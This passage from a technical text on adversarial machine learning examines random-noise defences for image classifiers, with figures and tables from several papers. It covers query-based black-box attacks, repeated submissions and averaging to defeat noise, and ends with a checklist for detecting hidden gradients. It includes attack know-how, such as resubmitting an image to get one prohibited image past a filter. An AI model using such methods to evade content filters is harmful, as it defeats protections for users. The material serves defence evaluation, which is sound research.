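Fresh noise gives the attacker a new chance with every submission. If an image fools the model with probability p each time, it succeeds at least once in k independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An image that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. Partly for this reason, Lucas and colleagues (2023) argued in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defenders should avoid randomness where they can.

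Test-time noise can even turn a failed transfer attack into a likely success. In the earlier illustration with a flat boundary, a transferred example stopped short of the noise-trained target's boundary, so without test-time noise it would have failed every time. Noise of σ = 0.1 moved it across the boundary on about 4.5% of draws. An attacker who submits it 20 times has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

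This matters most when a single success is enough, as when someone wants to get one prohibited image past a filter. It matters less if the model classifies a stream of images and acts on the majority. A defender can also classify several noisy copies of each image and use the majority label. If each copy has a 10% chance of being misclassified, the majority of five copies is wrong 0.9% of the time, and an attacker who submits the image 20 times has a 16% chance of succeeding at least once. Using more copies reduces the risk further, provided each copy's chance of being misclassified is below one half.

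Evaluators can also overrate an attack by counting one lucky misclassification as a success. To avoid this, Athalye and colleagues added a stricter test, which an attack passed only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Random resizing and padding still had 0.0% accuracy by that standard. An image that works 10% of the time would pass the test once in ten billion attempts, so evaluators need to know both how often an example works and how often it works at least once in repeated attempts.

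### Attackers who can only send queries

Small noise is most useful against an attacker who has no access to gradients and must estimate them from the model's outputs. Let f(x) be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which the attacker wants to push below zero. One common method chooses a random Gaussian direction u, moves the image a little way along it, and estimates the gradient as

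[f(x + h·u) − f(x)] / h · u

where h sets the size of the probe. The attacker averages many such estimates. Search attacks skip the gradient and simply keep any random change that lowers f.

If the defender adds noise to every query, both values of f are slightly wrong. Where f is roughly linear, the error in their difference is typically √2·σ/h times as large as the real difference. At σ = 0.02 and h = 0.001, it is 28 times as large. The attacker would have to average about 800 pairs of queries per direction to reduce the error to the size of the real difference. Increasing h to 0.028 would achieve the same without extra queries, but would make the estimate of the local gradient less accurate.

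Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that a bound on the attack's progress depends on this ratio of noise to probe size. In tests that supported this result, NES, a gradient-estimating attack, almost never failed on CIFAR-10 at σ = h = 0.01. But on ImageNet, raising the probe size h from 0.01 to 0.05 increased its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%, so attackers cannot keep enlarging their probes.

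Averaging helps some attacks much more than others. With noise of σ = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and a limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten outputs per image raised the success rate of Square Attack, a search attack, from 70% to 88%. For NES, Qin and colleagues raised the limit tenfold to accommodate the averaging. Its success rate rose from 52% to 66%, and the average successful attack took 5,763 queries instead of 1,448. On ImageNet, with the limit kept at 10,000, averaging made NES slightly worse because it left fewer queries for advancing the attack.

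The next table shows attack success on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 0.05, after Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of repeated queries for each attack. Bandit is another attack that estimates gradients.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 93.6% | 95% | 52% | 88% |
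| Noise training, then noise of σ = 0.05 | 92.4% | 48% | 16% | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19% | 38% | 50% |
| Adversarial training, then noise of σ = 0.05 | 87.4% | 16% | 11% | 27% |

Noise alone did little against two of the three tuned attacks. Fine-tuning the model on noisy images helped considerably. It also let the defender use 2.5 times as much noise, which the attackers had only a limited number of queries to remove. This result does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who expected randomised defences to work in this setting.

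*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported much stronger results with even less noise. On ImageNet, noise of σ = 0.01 lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Six attacks that use only the model's predicted label, with an l2 budget of 5 and up to 20,000 queries, succeeded 87.9% of the time on average without the noise and 10.0% with it. The attacks were tested only on images that the undefended model classified correctly.

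Three of the six attacks use only the predicted label, so they work close to the decision boundary, where tiny changes in the input can change that label. On CIFAR-10, the same noise changed the label on about a quarter of these attacks' queries but on only 2% of clean images, so it disrupts attackers far more often than ordinary users.

Byun and colleagues then let one of these attacks, HopSkipJump, send each CIFAR-10 image several times and use the most frequent label. Without a defence, it succeeded 89.2% of the time within 5,000 queries. With noise of σ = 0.01, its success depended on the total number of queries:

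| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

Repeating queries was wasteful with a budget of 10,000 queries but clearly worthwhile with 200,000, forty times as many as the attack needed against the undefended model. Byun and colleagues emphasise how many queries this takes. But the success rate was still rising, so the noise had increased the number of queries an attack needed without ruling it out.

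Noise alone also fails if the attacker has a good surrogate model. Byun and colleagues showed this with an attack that takes its search directions from other networks' gradients. Combining the noise with adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%, or to 16.4% excluding images that the defended model had misclassified from the start. The team did not expect small noise to stop ordinary transfer attacks either, since these do not rely on querying the target.

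In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) added the noise to a network's internal features instead of the image. This disturbs the attacker's measurements in the same way and has little effect on accuracy, but attackers can use the same kind of averaging against it.

**Smoothed classifiers.** A vote over many noisy copies of an input gives a query attacker steadier answers. Maho and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with three label-only attacks of up to 2,000 queries. The attacks needed larger perturbations when the vote used fewer copies, whereas a defender who wants a certificate needs more copies. Noise of σ = 0.05 lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while σ = 0.15 lowered it by 12 and made the model no more robust in practice. One attack, RayS, needed smaller perturbations against a smoothed,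 noise-trained network than against an ordinary ResNet-50.

The perturbations these attacks found were at least 30 times longer than the certified radii. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two, since the certified radii are conservative and the attacks were limited to few queries and noisy outputs.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) tested input noise of σ = 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The noise reduced clean accuracy by 1 percentage point.

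| Attack | No defence | Noise, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, l2 | 82.7% | 11.6% |
| Square Attack, l2 | 87.8% | 24.9% |
| Bandit, l∞ | 98.0% | 41.5% |
| SignHunter, l∞ | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| Square Attack, l∞ | 99.4% | 80.5% |
| BruSLe, few pixels | 79.8% | 82.9% |

The noise nearly stopped one attack but did not help against another. Square Attack with an l∞ budget changes whole patches of the image at once, so each query probably changes the scores by more than the noise does. Successful attacks took only 179 queries on average, compared with 112 without the noise. Javeri and colleagues did not try averaging against the Gaussian noise, so an attacker who did might do better still.

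Their own defence adds no noise but changes the class scores that the model returns, so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points in a misleading direction. It reduced Square Attack's l∞ success rate to 30.7% with no loss of accuracy. Repeating a query reveals nothing more, because the model always returns the same scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that changing only the returned scores has the general advantage of preserving the prediction, whereas changing the input may alter it. But if every prediction stays the same, a transferred example that fooled the model before will still fool it.

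### Checks for a hidden gradient

The checklist that learned weight noise passed came from Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The following checks combine the most useful of these signs with tests designed for noise:

- **Average the gradients, and keep adding draws until accuracy stops falling.** Compare the result with the same network trained and tested without noise. If the noisy network is no better, the boundary has probably not moved.
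- **Run a long attack with small steps and one draw per step.** If it beats the averaging attack, the averaging attack needs more steps or better settings.
- **Try transferred examples.** They should not work better than a white-box attack of the same size. A defence called thermometer encoding was 80% accurate under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under examples from another adversarially trained model, and a better white-box attack cut its accuracy to 30%.
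- **Increase the perturbation budget.** Accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach zero. If it levels off earlier, the attack is failing to find examples that must exist.
- **Submit each finished example many times.** Report how often it works and how often it works at least once.
- **For a defence against queries, raise the query limit as well as the number of repeats.** If success keeps rising, the defence has made attacks more expensive but has not removed the adversarial examples.
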